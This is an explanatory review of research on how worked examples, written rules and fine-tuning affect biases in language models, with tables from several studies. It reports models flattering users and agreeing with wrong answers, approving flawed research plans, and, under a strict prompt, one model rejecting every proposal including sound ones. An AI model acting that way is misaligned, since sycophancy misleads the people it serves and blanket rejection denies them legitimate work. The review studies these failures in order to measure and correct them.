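# Why worked examples in a prompt can worsen a language model's bias, and how written rules and fine-tuning compare

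## What are worked examples, written rules and fine-tuning?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pick up habits their developers did not want, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or praising weak work. Developers commonly try to correct such a habit by putting a complete example of the right behaviour in the prompt (a worked example), stating the rule in words (a written rule), or training the model further on corrected answers (fine-tuning). A correct example can make the habit stronger, even though it seems to leave the least room for misreading. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) asked models questions that invite a slur on a social group, such as whether men or women are lazier. They then tried placing seven similar questions, each with a proper refusal, before the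 real one. The results were inconsistent, and in some cases the models refused fewer biased questions with the examples than without them.

### A reviewer that approves too much

Suppose a research group uses a model to screen proposals before anyone pays for experiments. The model reads a hypothesis and an experimental plan, then writes a short review that ends with a verdict. It is too lenient and approves many plans that could not test their hypotheses.

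Real models have this fault. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, took 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and removed the results. They labelled each proposal sound or flawed using the soundness scores the conference's human reviewers had given the paper. Twelve models available in spring 2026 approved an average of 74.0% of the flawed proposals. The reviewers had seen the results and the models had not, so twelve researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of those the researchers thought unsound.

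Language models also tend to be favorable when they review finished papers. In *Gen-Review* (2025), a model with neutral instructions gave scores above the conference's acceptance threshold in all but 35 of its reviews, and its most common score meant "clear accept". *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews.

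What would the developer of the lenient reviewer give it? A *demonstration*, or worked example, is a task together with its answer, placed in the prompt (the text a model receives before it responds). A *raw example* is a demonstration in full, with its original structure, wording and steps. Here is an invented one:

> Proposal: Filtering web text with our classifier will make a small language model more accurate. We will train one model for three passes over the filtered text and another for one pass over the unfiltered text, then compare them on four standard benchmarks.
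>
> Review: The question is worth asking and the benchmarks are well chosen. But the first model gets three times as many passes over its data, so a higher score could come from longer training. The plan cannot test its hypothesis. Verdict: reject.

A *summarised rule* states in a sentence or two what the example is meant to teach, and leaves the example out:

> Reject a proposal if its planned comparison cannot separate the claimed cause from some other cause, however good the rest of the plan is.

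Fine-tuning data would consist of several hundred proposals, each with the review the model ought to have written:

> Input: the filtering proposal above. Target: its review, ending in "reject".
>
> Input: the same proposal with equal training for both models. Target: a review ending in "approve".

The developer uses these pairs once, in training, and afterwards the reviewer's prompt needs none of them.

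The raw example contains much more than its lesson. It opens with two compliments, concerns language models, runs to four sentences and puts the verdict last. All of that is *surface form*, meaning the wording, length, layout and order of a text, as distinct from the rule it illustrates. A model can copy the compliments as easily as the criticism. Raw examples for an agent, a model that works through many steps with tools, contain even more extra material because each is usually a *trajectory*, the full record of the agent's actions and observations on one task.

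### Scoring the habit

A *behavioural bias* here means a systematic tendency in a model's answers or actions to depart from a stated standard. A reviewer that errs at random, too harsh as often as too kind, is inaccurate but not biased in this sense. For the lenient reviewer, the standard is a set of human soundness labels.

The score is the share of flawed proposals that the model approves. Salimian and colleagues instead measure the share of answers that are not biased. If a model gives *m* biased answers to *N* questions, its "bias resiliency" is (1 − *m*/*N*) × 100, so 77 biased answers to 385 questions give a score of 80%. Either score means little without a baseline, which is the same model's score on the same items with a prompt that contains no correction. If the reviewer approves 74% of flawed proposals at baseline and 80% once the developer has added the rejecting review, the example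 has made the bias worse.

That score is not enough on its own, because a reviewer that rejects every proposal gets a perfect one. Ho and colleagues encountered this problem. They also tried a strict prompt that told the models to assume a proposal was weak unless the evidence clearly showed otherwise. The table gives the approval rates in per cent.

| | Ordinary prompt: flawed | Ordinary prompt: sound | Strict prompt: flawed | Strict prompt: sound |
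|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 models | 74.0 | 91.8 | 19.9 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 74.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8 | 97.2 | 27.8 | 66.4 |

The strict rule made the typical model reject far more proposals but didn't make it better at telling sound ones from flawed ones. The gap between a model's approval rates for sound and flawed proposals is a rough measure of that ability, and the average gap went from 17.8 points to 16.3 under the rule. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, since its gap widened from about 25 points to about 39. GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099 proposals, including the sound ones. Judging models only by how rarely they approved flawed proposals would make the rule look very successful and wrongly rank GPT-5.4 above Claude Opus 4.6.

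Overall accuracy does not solve the problem either. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge whether feedback on students' Python programs was valid. The models recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time, but invalid feedback typically less than 25% of the time. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved every item would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

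A raw approval rate also depends on what happens to be in the pile. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats a judge as having two separate accuracies: *q*₁, the probability that it accepts a good item, and *q*₀, the probability that it rejects a bad one. If a share θ of the items is good, the expected approval rate is

θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀).

A judge with *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.7 has an expected approval rate of 0.3 + 0.6θ, which equals the true share of good items, θ, only when θ is 0.75. The approval rate overstates that share when θ is lower and understates it when θ is higher. So if the lenient reviewer's overall approval rate drops after a correction, the reviewer may have improved, the reviewer may have started rejecting more good proposals, or this month's proposals may be weaker. Reporting *q*₁ and *q*₀ separately, on the same items before and after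 the correction, distinguishes these cases.

### Prompting and training

A language model uses the text so far to compute how probable each possible next piece of text is. The computation depends on billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the now standard way of building these models. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge amount of text by having it predict missing or future words, and then adapt it to particular uses by fine-tuning its weights or by prompting it.

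Prompting does not change the model's weights. Any change in the model's behaviour comes from the text in the prompt and lasts only while that text is there. This kind of change is called *in-context learning*. A *zero-shot* prompt contains no worked examples, a *one-shot* prompt contains one, and a *few-shot* prompt contains several. A prompt that states a rule at length but gives no example is still zero-shot, so when a study reports that its zero-shot version did best, that version may have included detailed written rules.

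Few-shot prompting in its present form goes back to Brown and colleagues, who presented the model GPT-3 in 2020. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable*, credit them with introducing in-context learning and the zero-, one- and few-shot settings. Schoch and Ji's example is a list of labelled sentences, such as "Knitting is fun" (positive) and "It's miserably cold outside" (negative), followed by a last sentence that the model has to label. The model can infer from the list that the task is to sort sentences by mood, without being told so in words.

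This became the default advice partly because a handful of examples could often replace the labelled data and training that a new task had usually required. GPT-3 had no special training in following instructions, so an example was often the clearest way to show it what was wanted. Examples also work on commercial models whose weights the customer cannot change, which is one reason Salimian and colleagues tested them. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) calls example responses a popular way around the ambiguity of words, but warns that models pick up accidental features of the examples instead of the intended pattern.

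*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) does change the weights. The developer collects inputs with target answers, and training adjusts the weights in small steps to make those answers more probable. The choice of data matters for the same reason as the second approval rate, because a reviewer trained only on rejections could learn to reject everything. Salimian and colleagues faced a similar risk, so they built a training set of 5,390 items, half of them biased questions with a standard refusal and half ordinary factual questions with ordinary answers.

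Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computation and memory. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that needs less of both because it freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. It replaces a large weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is tall and thin, *A* is short and wide, and *BA* is multiplied by a scaling factor. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 64 columns and *A* has 64 rows (a "rank" of 64), together they hold about 524,000, or 3% as many. A small amount of training data can also be enough. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) trained added components of rank 64 to counter social stereotypes, using 500 corrective examples, 100 general ones and 90 training steps.

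### Format, task and habit

Developers put examples into prompts for at least three different purposes, and success at one of them says little about the others.

An example can set the format of a model's answers. If every review has to end with a one-word verdict, showing one such review is quick and usually clear. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) reports what looks like this effect in a system that answers questions about videos. Examples with answers several words long pushed the model towards longer answers. On a test whose reference answers were phrases, a single example raised the average score by about 6 points, though with only five sets of examples that gain could be due to chance. Where the reference answers were mostly single words, the score fell by about 3 points.

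An example can also convey a task, as the list of cheerful and gloomy sentences does. The model may already be able to sort sentences by mood and need the examples only to show that this is the task.

Changing a *habit* is a different matter, because the model may already know both the format and the task. GPT-5.4 is a good illustration. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and swapped in datasets and metrics from an unrelated field, so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypotheses. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%, so it plainly knows that a bad experiment is grounds for rejection. Yet with one real proposal, which promised a more efficient system, it remarked that the plan included no measurement of efficiency and approved it anyway. A worked example of a critical review would tell such a model little that it does not already know. What has to change is how much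 a flaw counts against the verdict. (This cannot be the whole story of leniency. The narrow average gap between the two approval rates suggests that many of the models also miss subtle flaws altogether.)

Examples can affect a model in ways their author did not intend. Ahmad and colleagues' examples also included verdicts, and a second model used them when judging whether the answers about the videos were right. When three of the four examples were acceptances, that judge accepted 86.0% of the answers on one test, while human annotators accepted 56.5%. When three of the four were rejections, it accepted 58.0%, close to the 55% or so it accepted with an even split. This difference between the two skews needs to be replicated, because each skew was tested with only one set of examples and the set with more acceptances also had a different mix of questions. Still, it suggests that showing a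 lenient judge more rejections may not make it stricter.

Balanced examples can shift verdicts as well. In *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026), models had to recognise expressions such as "take a walk", in which the verb contributes little of the meaning, and received one labelled example of each class. With these examples, Llama 3.1 8B answered yes too often, getting 87.8% of the true cases right but only 28.6% of the look-alikes, while Qwen 2.5 leaned towards no. The study concludes that the examples, though meant to explain the task, mainly shifted each model's threshold for answering yes.

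## Have worked examples been seen to worsen a bias?

Yes, several studies have found that a bias grew after worked examples were added to the prompt. Most of those examples were meant to teach a task, and the increase in bias was a side effect. Fewer studies have tested examples written to correct the bias itself. None of those described here compares a raw example, a summary of it and fine-tuning, though Raj and colleagues come closest.

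### The nearest thing to a three-way test

Raj and colleagues turned each of five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people into a three-step procedure for a model. "Stereotype replacement", for instance, tells the model to recognise a stereotype, reflect on why it may be wrong and replace it with something fairer. In the rule condition, the prompt contains only the instruction. In the rule-and-example condition, it also contains a worked example that applies all three steps to the claim that women are too emotional to be good leaders. In the fine-tuning condition, the prompt contains neither, because the model has already been trained with LoRA on biased statements and their three-step corrections.

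One of their tests, StereoSet, measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a less stereotyped one. An unbiased model would score 50.

| StereoSet score | No correction | Rule | Rule and example | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3 | 50.2 | 29.6 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0 | 53.8 | 29.3 | 60.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 57.6 | 45.1 | 33.7 | 57.6 |

Raj and colleagues define bias as the distance from 50. The rule alone brought all three models closer to 50, and fine-tuning alone hardly moved them. Adding the example to the prompt pushed all three far past 50, more than doubling each model's original bias.

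With the example, the models went from favouring stereotyped sentences to favouring less stereotyped ones about 70% of the time. The example overcorrected the original bias rather than strengthening it. The result is still a bias, because the standard is 50%, but it calls for a weaker correction.

On CrowS-Pairs, a similar test, the overshoot looks even larger. Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.2 with no correction, 49.7 with the rule and 20.9 with the rule and example. But the paper's tables disagree about the rule's effect on this test. The table of raw scores shows the rule reducing bias in all three models, while the table of confidence intervals shows it increasing bias. The two tables agree closely on StereoSet, so the StereoSet results are more reliable. On BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups, every model scored exactly zero with the rule and example. Zero is the ideal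 score, but a zero from every model more likely means that they had stopped giving informative answers.

The effect of an example on its own is also unclear, because the example never appears without the rule. The prompt with the example also adds a line warning that the input may contain or trigger bias, and that warning could have caused part of the overshoot. The example is complete, but it shows the model how to rewrite a prejudiced claim, which is a different task from choosing between two sentences.

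The same example did not worsen bias when the models used it to revise an answer. In this condition, they first responded freely and then revised their response using the rule. Adding the example moved their StereoSet scores slightly closer to 50, from 45.1, 46.8 and 47.7 with the rule alone to 46.7, 47.6 and 48.9. Revision roughly doubled the computing time.

The overshoot did not clearly carry over to free writing either. Raj and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B continue sentences about people from different groups, and a classifier judged 10.7% of the continuations negative with no correction, 5.6% with the rule, and 7.8% with the rule and example. The improvement from 10.7% to 7.8% is small enough to be due to chance.

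*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) compares a written warning with fine-tuning for a model that overreacts to recent information when it makes forecasts. The warning, which told the model not to extrapolate, reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. After fine-tuning, the bias was no longer statistically significant. Comparing worked examples, written rules and fine-tuning therefore requires combining results from studies that used different models, biases and measures.

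### Seven refusals that backfired

Salimian and colleagues tested corrective examples without an accompanying rule. They drew 385 questions for testing and another 385 for training from BiasAsker, an existing collection of 8,978 questions that compare two social groups on some attribute. They then reworded each question in six ways that should leave the right response unchanged. Software testers call such a rewording rule a *metamorphic relation*.

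Four of the rewordings add something before the question: a remark that it is purely hypothetical, an appeal to academic curiosity, a request to assume that both groups are in identical circumstances, or a loosely related sentence from another dataset. Of the other two, one negates the opposite attribute, changing "are dishonest" to "are not honest", and the other swaps the order of the groups. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, checked that each rewording kept the question's meaning.

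Small changes to a prompt could turn a refusal into a biased answer. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer whether farmers or politicians have uglier children, but answered "Farmers" when the question began with an instruction to assume identical circumstances. Adding a related sentence before the questions lowered the model's bias resiliency, the share of its answers that were not biased, from 61.3% to 33.8%.

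The seven examples, one for each category of social group, came from the same process. Each paired a reworded question with a stock reply: "No.", "I can't answer that." or "It's not fair to say that." The replies contained no reasoning. Salimian and colleagues tried the examples on three models and also fine-tuned the same models. The table gives bias resiliency and accuracy on ordinary factual questions, both in per cent.

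| | Resiliency: no correction | Seven examples | Fine-tuned | Ordinary questions: no correction | Seven examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.7 | 40.8 | 88.9 | 54.3 | 57.4 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.0 | 68.8 | 88.8 | 53.2 | 50.2 | 52.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54.9 | 61.0 | 87.6 | 45.8 | 43.6 | 44.4 |

The examples significantly lowered resiliency in two of the three models. The test set had 2,695 questions, including rewordings, so Llama 3.1 8B gave about 375 more biased answers after seeing seven correct refusals than after seeing none. The DeepSeek model improved by about six points. Salimian and colleagues suggest that it benefited from the safety training of the larger model whose outputs it learned from, but they did not test this.

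Salimian and colleagues propose that the examples may have reinforced harmful associations. Their score can't confirm this, because it counts any clear choice between two groups as biased, whether or not the choice matches a stereotype. For instance, "Farmers" counts as a biased answer to the question about ugly children, though no familiar stereotype links the two. The score measures how readily a model answers a question it should decline. Perhaps the examples simply made the Llama models readier to answer questions of any kind. Llama 3.1 8B fits that explanation, since it also did better on ordinary questions, but Llama 3.2 3B did worse on both kinds. Whatever the cause, the examples increased the behavior they were meant to correct. This result comes from a single set of seven examples, however, and a different seven might have worked better.

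Fine-tuning brought all three models to about 88% with no significant loss on ordinary questions. The gains were uneven, and the two Llama models reached only 61.0% and 64.9% on questions about age. The comparison also gave fine-tuning an advantage, because the training data had 2,695 refusals while the prompt had seven. Those 2,695 refusals followed the same question templates, rewordings and stock replies as the test, though the underlying questions were different. None of the ordinary questions compared social groups, so a model that had learned to refuse every such comparison, even a fair one such as whether women live longer than men, would have scored just as well on them.

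### A stronger bias or a different threshold?

Suppose a model sorts items into two classes, "yes" and "no". Let *a* be the share of true yes items that it labels yes, and *b* the share of true no items that it wrongly labels yes. As with the reviewers' approval rates, the gap *a* − *b* measures how well the model tells the classes apart. Its lean towards yes is the share of items it labels yes minus the share that really are yes. An example that only shifts the model's threshold for labelling an item yes moves *a* and *b* in the same direction. Whether this worsens the bias depends on where the model started. A model that labels too few items yes may improve, or it may overshoot and label too many.

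Zamanifard, Goudarzi and Robb (2026), in *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student-AI Dialogues*, report enough detail to separate these effects. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to infer students' learning styles from conversations with a chatbot, and compared the answers with a questionnaire that 153 students had filled in. The questionnaire sorts people into pairs of types, such as "sensing" learners, who prefer concrete facts, and "intuitive" learners, who prefer abstract ideas. (Zamanifard and colleagues treat the types as convenient labels and make no claim that they are fixed traits.)

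The prompt contained no examples in one condition and 60 labelled examples in the other. Zamanifard and colleagues included the examples to teach the task. They also wanted to know whether the examples would reduce bias, but did not design them to correct it. The table shows how many students of each type the models identified correctly.

| Type (number of students) | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, 60 examples | Gemini, no examples | Gemini, 60 examples |
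|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing (114) | 96 | 112 | 107 | 108 |
| Intuitive (39) | 11 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Sequential (98) | 90 | 83 | 92 | 82 |
| Global (55) | 13 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Active (80) | 23 | 55 | 78 | 73 |
| Reflective (73) | 65 | 30 | 3 | 9 |

GPT-4o already labeled too many students as sensing learners, and the examples made this bias worse. It gave that label to 81% of students without examples and 99% with them, while the true share was 74.5%. Its accuracy still rose from 70% to 73%, because most students were sensing learners.

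The examples had a different effect when GPT-4o had to tell sequential learners, who work step by step, from global learners, who start from the whole picture. It called 86% of students sequential without examples and 88% with them, so its lean barely changed. But the gap between *a* and *b* fell from about 15 points to slightly below zero. GPT-4o lost what little ability it had to tell the two types apart, which a shift in threshold would not explain.

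On the third pair, active and reflective, GPT-4o's bias changed direction and shrank. The true share of active students was 52%, and GPT-4o went from labelling 20% of students active, which is 32 points too low, to labelling 64% active, which is 12 points too high. Gemini's biases on this pair and on the sequential–global pair shrank slightly, and its change on sensing and intuitive learners was only one or two students. The study therefore shows examples clearly amplifying bias in one of six cases.

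The task may be part of the cause. Always guessing "sensing" would have been right 74.5% of the time, and neither model beat that figure. If short conversations reveal very little about learning style, a model can rely on little except how common each label is. Zamanifard and colleagues drew the examples at random and balanced them only as far as their uneven sample allowed, so the more common type may have outnumbered the other in the examples too.

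The findings of *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* look different once its results without examples are included. Its 147 test sentences were in Turkish, and 49 contained the kind of expression the models had to find. Its examples, too, were meant only to teach the task, and each was a complete sentence with its label and no explanation.

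Without examples, all three models answered no to almost everything. Llama 3.1 8B found none of the 49 expressions, GPT-OSS 20B found three and Qwen 2.5 14B found six. With one labelled example of each class, they found 43, 41 and 24 respectively. The examples moved every model towards yes, but Llama and Qwen ended up with opposite biases. Llama now answered yes too often, wrongly doing so for 61 of the other 98 sentences, up from three, while Qwen still leaned towards no and missed 25 expressions.

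A changed threshold is only part of the explanation here. Qwen's wrong yeses fell from 11 to two while its right ones rose from six to 24, which a shift in threshold alone could not produce. The gap between *a* and *b* widened in all three models, even in Llama, where it went from about −3 points to 26, so the examples in this study helped every model with the task. Llama still had the worst result. Its overall accuracy fell from 64.6% to 54.4% because it said yes far too often, adding more wrong yeses than right ones. A prompt with several examples of each class reduced Llama's wrong yeses to 43, and Llama still found all the expressions it had found before.

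The label on a single example can matter too. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), models judged how one sentence relates to another. A complete example labelled "entailment", meaning that the first sentence implies the second, gave the best one-shot results in most cases. But on one of the datasets, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 were better calibrated with no example than with one example of any label.

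### When accuracy and bias rise together

The last two studies looked at biases in which label a model prefers, but examples that teach a task can also affect how a model treats different groups of people. In *The Silent Amplifier*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Guo, Gao and colleagues had models name the emotion in sentences about people whose names or pronouns indicated gender or race. The prompt included brief but complete examples, each a sentence with its correct emotion, whose only purpose was to teach the task. One of the paper's measures of gender bias is the difference between a model's accuracy on sentences about women and on sentences about men.

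Guo and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the examples. With GPT-Neo 2.7B, randomly chosen examples gave an average accuracy of 77% and an average gender gap of 4 points. Choosing examples by perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to the model, raised accuracy to 82% but doubled the gap to 8 points. A method that looks for examples that are both relevant and varied reached 89% accuracy with a gap of 3 points. Choosing examples in a way that improves accuracy can therefore either increase or reduce bias.

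The paper's larger claim, that examples amplify bias, relies mainly on the worst result across many random draws of examples. For OPT-6.7B, random sets of examples produced a gender gap of 4 points on average, but the worst set produced 13. Changing the examples adds a source of variation, so the worst few-shot result could exceed the worst zero-shot result even if the average bias stayed the same. The worst result matters to a developer who will pick one set of examples and keep it, since that set may be a bad one, but it does not show that a typical set makes the bias worse.

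In one of the bad cases, OPT-6.7B recognised sadness in 52% of the sad sentences about women and 68% of those about men when it had no examples. With examples, the figures were 88% and 42%. The gap reversed and nearly tripled, which a general change in how often the model answered "sadness" would not explain, because that would have moved both figures the same way. With examples, the model also labelled more than half of the sad sentences about men as fearful. Balancing the examples by gender did not adequately fix the problem for this model, as the average accuracy gap stayed at 4 points and the worst at 13. Most of the models in these experiments are old, from the GPT-J, OPT and Llama 2 generation, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to current systems.

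Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, seem at first to contradict this. They found that a model's biases stayed much the same whatever examples they put in the prompt. They gave the model sentences containing two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which occupation the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, they subtracted the rate at which the model picked it when the pronoun was female from the rate when the pronoun was male. The model's overall bias is the average size of these differences, ignoring their direction.

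They then gave Llama 3 8B between 20 and 100 examples, each a complete question with its correct answer. Some sets contained only answers that fit gender stereotypes, some contained only answers that went against them, and some contained a mixture that included sentences where the right answer was "unknown". In every case, the model's biases across occupations correlated at 0.90 or higher with those it showed before any prompting for the task.

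A correlation describes the pattern of a bias and ignores its size. If an example halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation with the original biases would still be 1. The sizes did change:

| Llama 3 8B | Overall bias (%) | Accuracy on unambiguous sentences (%) | Correlation with original biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 27.8 | 94.9 | 0.98 |
| 100 examples that fit stereotypes | 30.6 | 96.9 | 0.97 |
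| 100 examples against stereotypes | 20.6 | 90.5 | 0.92 |
| 100 mixed examples | 18.3 | 83.1 | 0.91 |

The examples that fit stereotypes raised both accuracy and bias, as some of Guo and colleagues' examples did. The harm came from which correct answers the set contained. Because every answer was correct, a developer who checked the examples one at a time would have found nothing wrong. The examples that went against stereotypes reduced the bias. When Sivakumar and colleagues chose ones featuring the occupations on which the model was most biased, the overall bias figure fell to 15.1%.

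The lower bias with the mixed set is harder to interpret, because accuracy fell by almost 12 points. Some of the set's examples had "unknown" as the answer, and the model may have learned to give that answer more often. That would reduce the measured bias, since a model that picks neither occupation can't favour one of them, but it wouldn't make the model's remaining choices any fairer.

Sivakumar and colleagues also tried written corrections on the same model. A general instruction to avoid bias lowered the figure only from 27.8% to 25.8%. Statements that reversed the stereotypes, such as that all flutists are men and all drummers are women, lowered it to 18.1%, and changing "all" to "most" lowered it to 9.3%. With both versions, the correlation with the original biases became negative, so occupations that the model had associated with men now tended to lean towards women. The "all" version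 also cut accuracy on unambiguous sentences that fit the stereotypes from 98.4% to 80.5%, which suggests that the model was now avoiding the stereotyped answer even when it was clearly correct.

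## When do worked examples reduce a bias?

Worked examples can also reduce a bias, sometimes by a lot. Some of the most direct evidence is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. The examples that look best suited to reducing sycophancy did not work best.

### Correcting a mistaken user

In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions, each with a user's wrong guess. In one question, the user suggests that the seasons come from the Earth's changing distance from the Sun. The sycophancy rate is the share of responses that pick the user's wrong option.

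Chen and colleagues mainly tested a way to adjust a model's internal activity while it runs, and compared it with four other methods, including putting examples in the prompt. They wrote two kinds of example, both of which show the model reasoning through a question for which the user has suggested an answer. In a correcting example, the user's answer is wrong and the model gives the right one. In an agreeing example, the user's answer is right and the model agrees. Each prompt contained either three or eight examples, all of the same kind.

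The paper reports that examples reduced sycophancy by an average of 13.4 percentage points. This was the best result among the four comparison methods, just ahead of the 13.2 points from a simpler adjustment of internal activity. But the average uses whichever prompt did best for each model on each test, so a developer, who has to choose a prompt in advance, should expect a smaller reduction. The size of the average is also uncertain, because the same calculation on the paper's detailed results gives 18.4 points.

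The next table uses those detailed results to show the sycophancy rate for each prompt, rather than only for the best one each time. The rates are percentages, averaged over the three models.

| Test | No examples | 3 correcting | 8 correcting | 3 agreeing | 8 agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about language tasks | 57.5 | 56.4 | 63.3 | 51.8 | 54.7 |
| Feedback | 75.2 | 51.9 | 56.5 | 48.2 | 40.6 |
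| Mathematics | 17.9 | 18.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 | 16.0 |
| Average | 50.2 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 39.6 | 37.1 |

Correcting examples helped on average, but they made two of the three models more sycophantic on the claims. With three correcting examples, Qwen 2.5's sycophancy rate rose from 45.1% to 58.5% and Llama 3.1's rose from 53.1% to 66.7%. Gemma 2's rate fell from 74.4% to 43.9% with the same prompt, but returned to 74.4% with eight examples.

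Examples in which the answer agreed with the user did better on average, which is odd because a sycophantic model would also agree. Perhaps the models copied the habit of working out the answer first, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this. It also wouldn't explain why the agreeing examples did better, since both kinds contained reasoning.

A large part of the average improvement comes from Qwen 2.5 on the feedback test, where its rate fell from 81.9% to between 20.7% and 44.0%. The starting figure is doubtful because elsewhere the paper reports a rate of 43.1% for the same model on that test with no adjustment. Against that baseline, three correcting examples did not lower the rate. Without Qwen 2.5's results on this test, eight correcting examples raise the average rate by about 2 points, and the other three prompts lower it by 4 to 7.

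These rates also cover only users who are wrong, so they would not expose a model that had learned to contradict everyone.

### People's choices as examples

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) used human behaviour as the standard. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that leaves people free to choose any of them, such as marking one as the default. In their game, a player picks one of several baskets of prizes. The number of each prize in a basket is hidden in a table, and the player loses points for uncovering a number. In some rounds, the game first offers a default basket, which the player can accept without uncovering any numbers.

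The examples were 12 complete games played by people. Six had no nudge, and in the other six a default was offered, which the player accepted in three games and declined in three. In games without a nudge, Cherep and colleagues compared how many numbers models and people uncovered before choosing. Their measure, *D*, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

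With the examples, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3-Mini moved closer to people, with *D* between 0.16 and 0.34. GPT-4o's *D* had started above 0.7. Three smaller models, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, stayed further away, with *D* between 0.44 and 0.61.

Examples of the same kind made Gemini 1.5 Pro less like people in two other versions of the game. In the version that sometimes suggests a basket, its *D* rose from 0.17 without examples to at least 0.34 with them. In the version that sometimes makes one prize cheaper to check, its *D* rose from 0.16 to at least 0.36, although Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 0.98 to 0.5 or less. A model that already behaves much like people has little to gain from a few example games, and an unusual sample can make it less like them. These samples were somewhat unusual because Cherep and colleagues left out every game in which the person had uncovered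 nothing.

Cherep and colleagues found that examples did not remove the models' excessive sensitivity to nudges, even though half of the nudged games in the default examples showed a person declining the default. People ended up with the default basket in about 88% of the games that offered one, while GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-Mini took it almost every time. Some models learned to gather information more like people do but were still too easily nudged.

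### Choosing examples for each task

The largest gains from worked examples come in agent tasks. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-4o on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as sending emails and making payments in simulated apps. They had the agent solve practice tasks, kept the step-by-step solutions that passed automatic checks, and used them as examples for new tasks. For comparison, they used one fixed solution that a person had written.

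In the table, "reliability" is the share of tasks that the agent completed in repeated runs, and "robustness" is the share of scenarios in which it completed all three versions of a task. All figures are percentages.

| Trajectories in the prompt | Tasks completed | Reliability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 22.0 | 15.2 |
| One fixed, handwritten | 50.6 | 40.5 | 30.4 |
| One chosen at random | 58.9 | 43.5 | 37.5 |
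| One from a similar task | 64.0 | 57.1 | 44.6 |
| Two chosen at random | 58.9 | 45.8 | 33.9 |
| Two chosen together for the task | 65.8 | 61.3 | 53.6 |

Two trajectories chosen for the task beat the fixed one by 20.8 points on reliability and 23.2 on robustness. Those examples also differed in number and in who wrote them, so comparing chosen trajectories with the same number of random ones is a better test of relevance. Two chosen trajectories beat two random ones by 15.5 points on reliability and 19.7 on robustness, so relevance accounts for much of the gain.

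The advantage was smaller on a set of tasks involving apps that appeared in none of the examples. The model completed 38.7% of those tasks when given two chosen trajectories and 33.6% when given the fixed one. The examples were less useful for these tasks, though the tasks were also more complex.

Each extra whole trajectory added roughly 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per task, because the model has to reread it at every step. Gupta and colleagues therefore also tried snippets. At each step, the system searched the stored trajectories for a thought similar to the agent's latest one, then showed the agent the step containing that thought and the step after it. The system removed the snippets once the agent had acted. Snippets generally helped and added few tokens, but they helped less than whole trajectories and did not raise the completion rate of an agent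 that already had two well-chosen trajectories.

With those two trajectories, GPT-4o also completed more tasks than agents trained by supervised fine-tuning, the best of which completed 58.3%. But the trained agents used a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 32B, so this comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

These gains are in task performance, where an agent can learn something it may not know from a trajectory, such as how to request a payment. They may not carry over to correcting a habit.

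### Do strong models still gain?

Worked examples often don't help models solve mathematics problems. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave models school and competition problems with up to eight fully worked solutions. Every prompt, with or without examples, told the model to reason step by step. Models such as Qwen 2.5 72B usually did as well or better without the examples. Older or very small models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still did better with them.

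Some of the apparent benefit of examples came from the scoring. The prompt told the models to put the final answer in a box, but common evaluation software took the last number in the response as the answer. The examples led models to end with the answer, so the software marked more responses correct. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, the prompt without examples did best.

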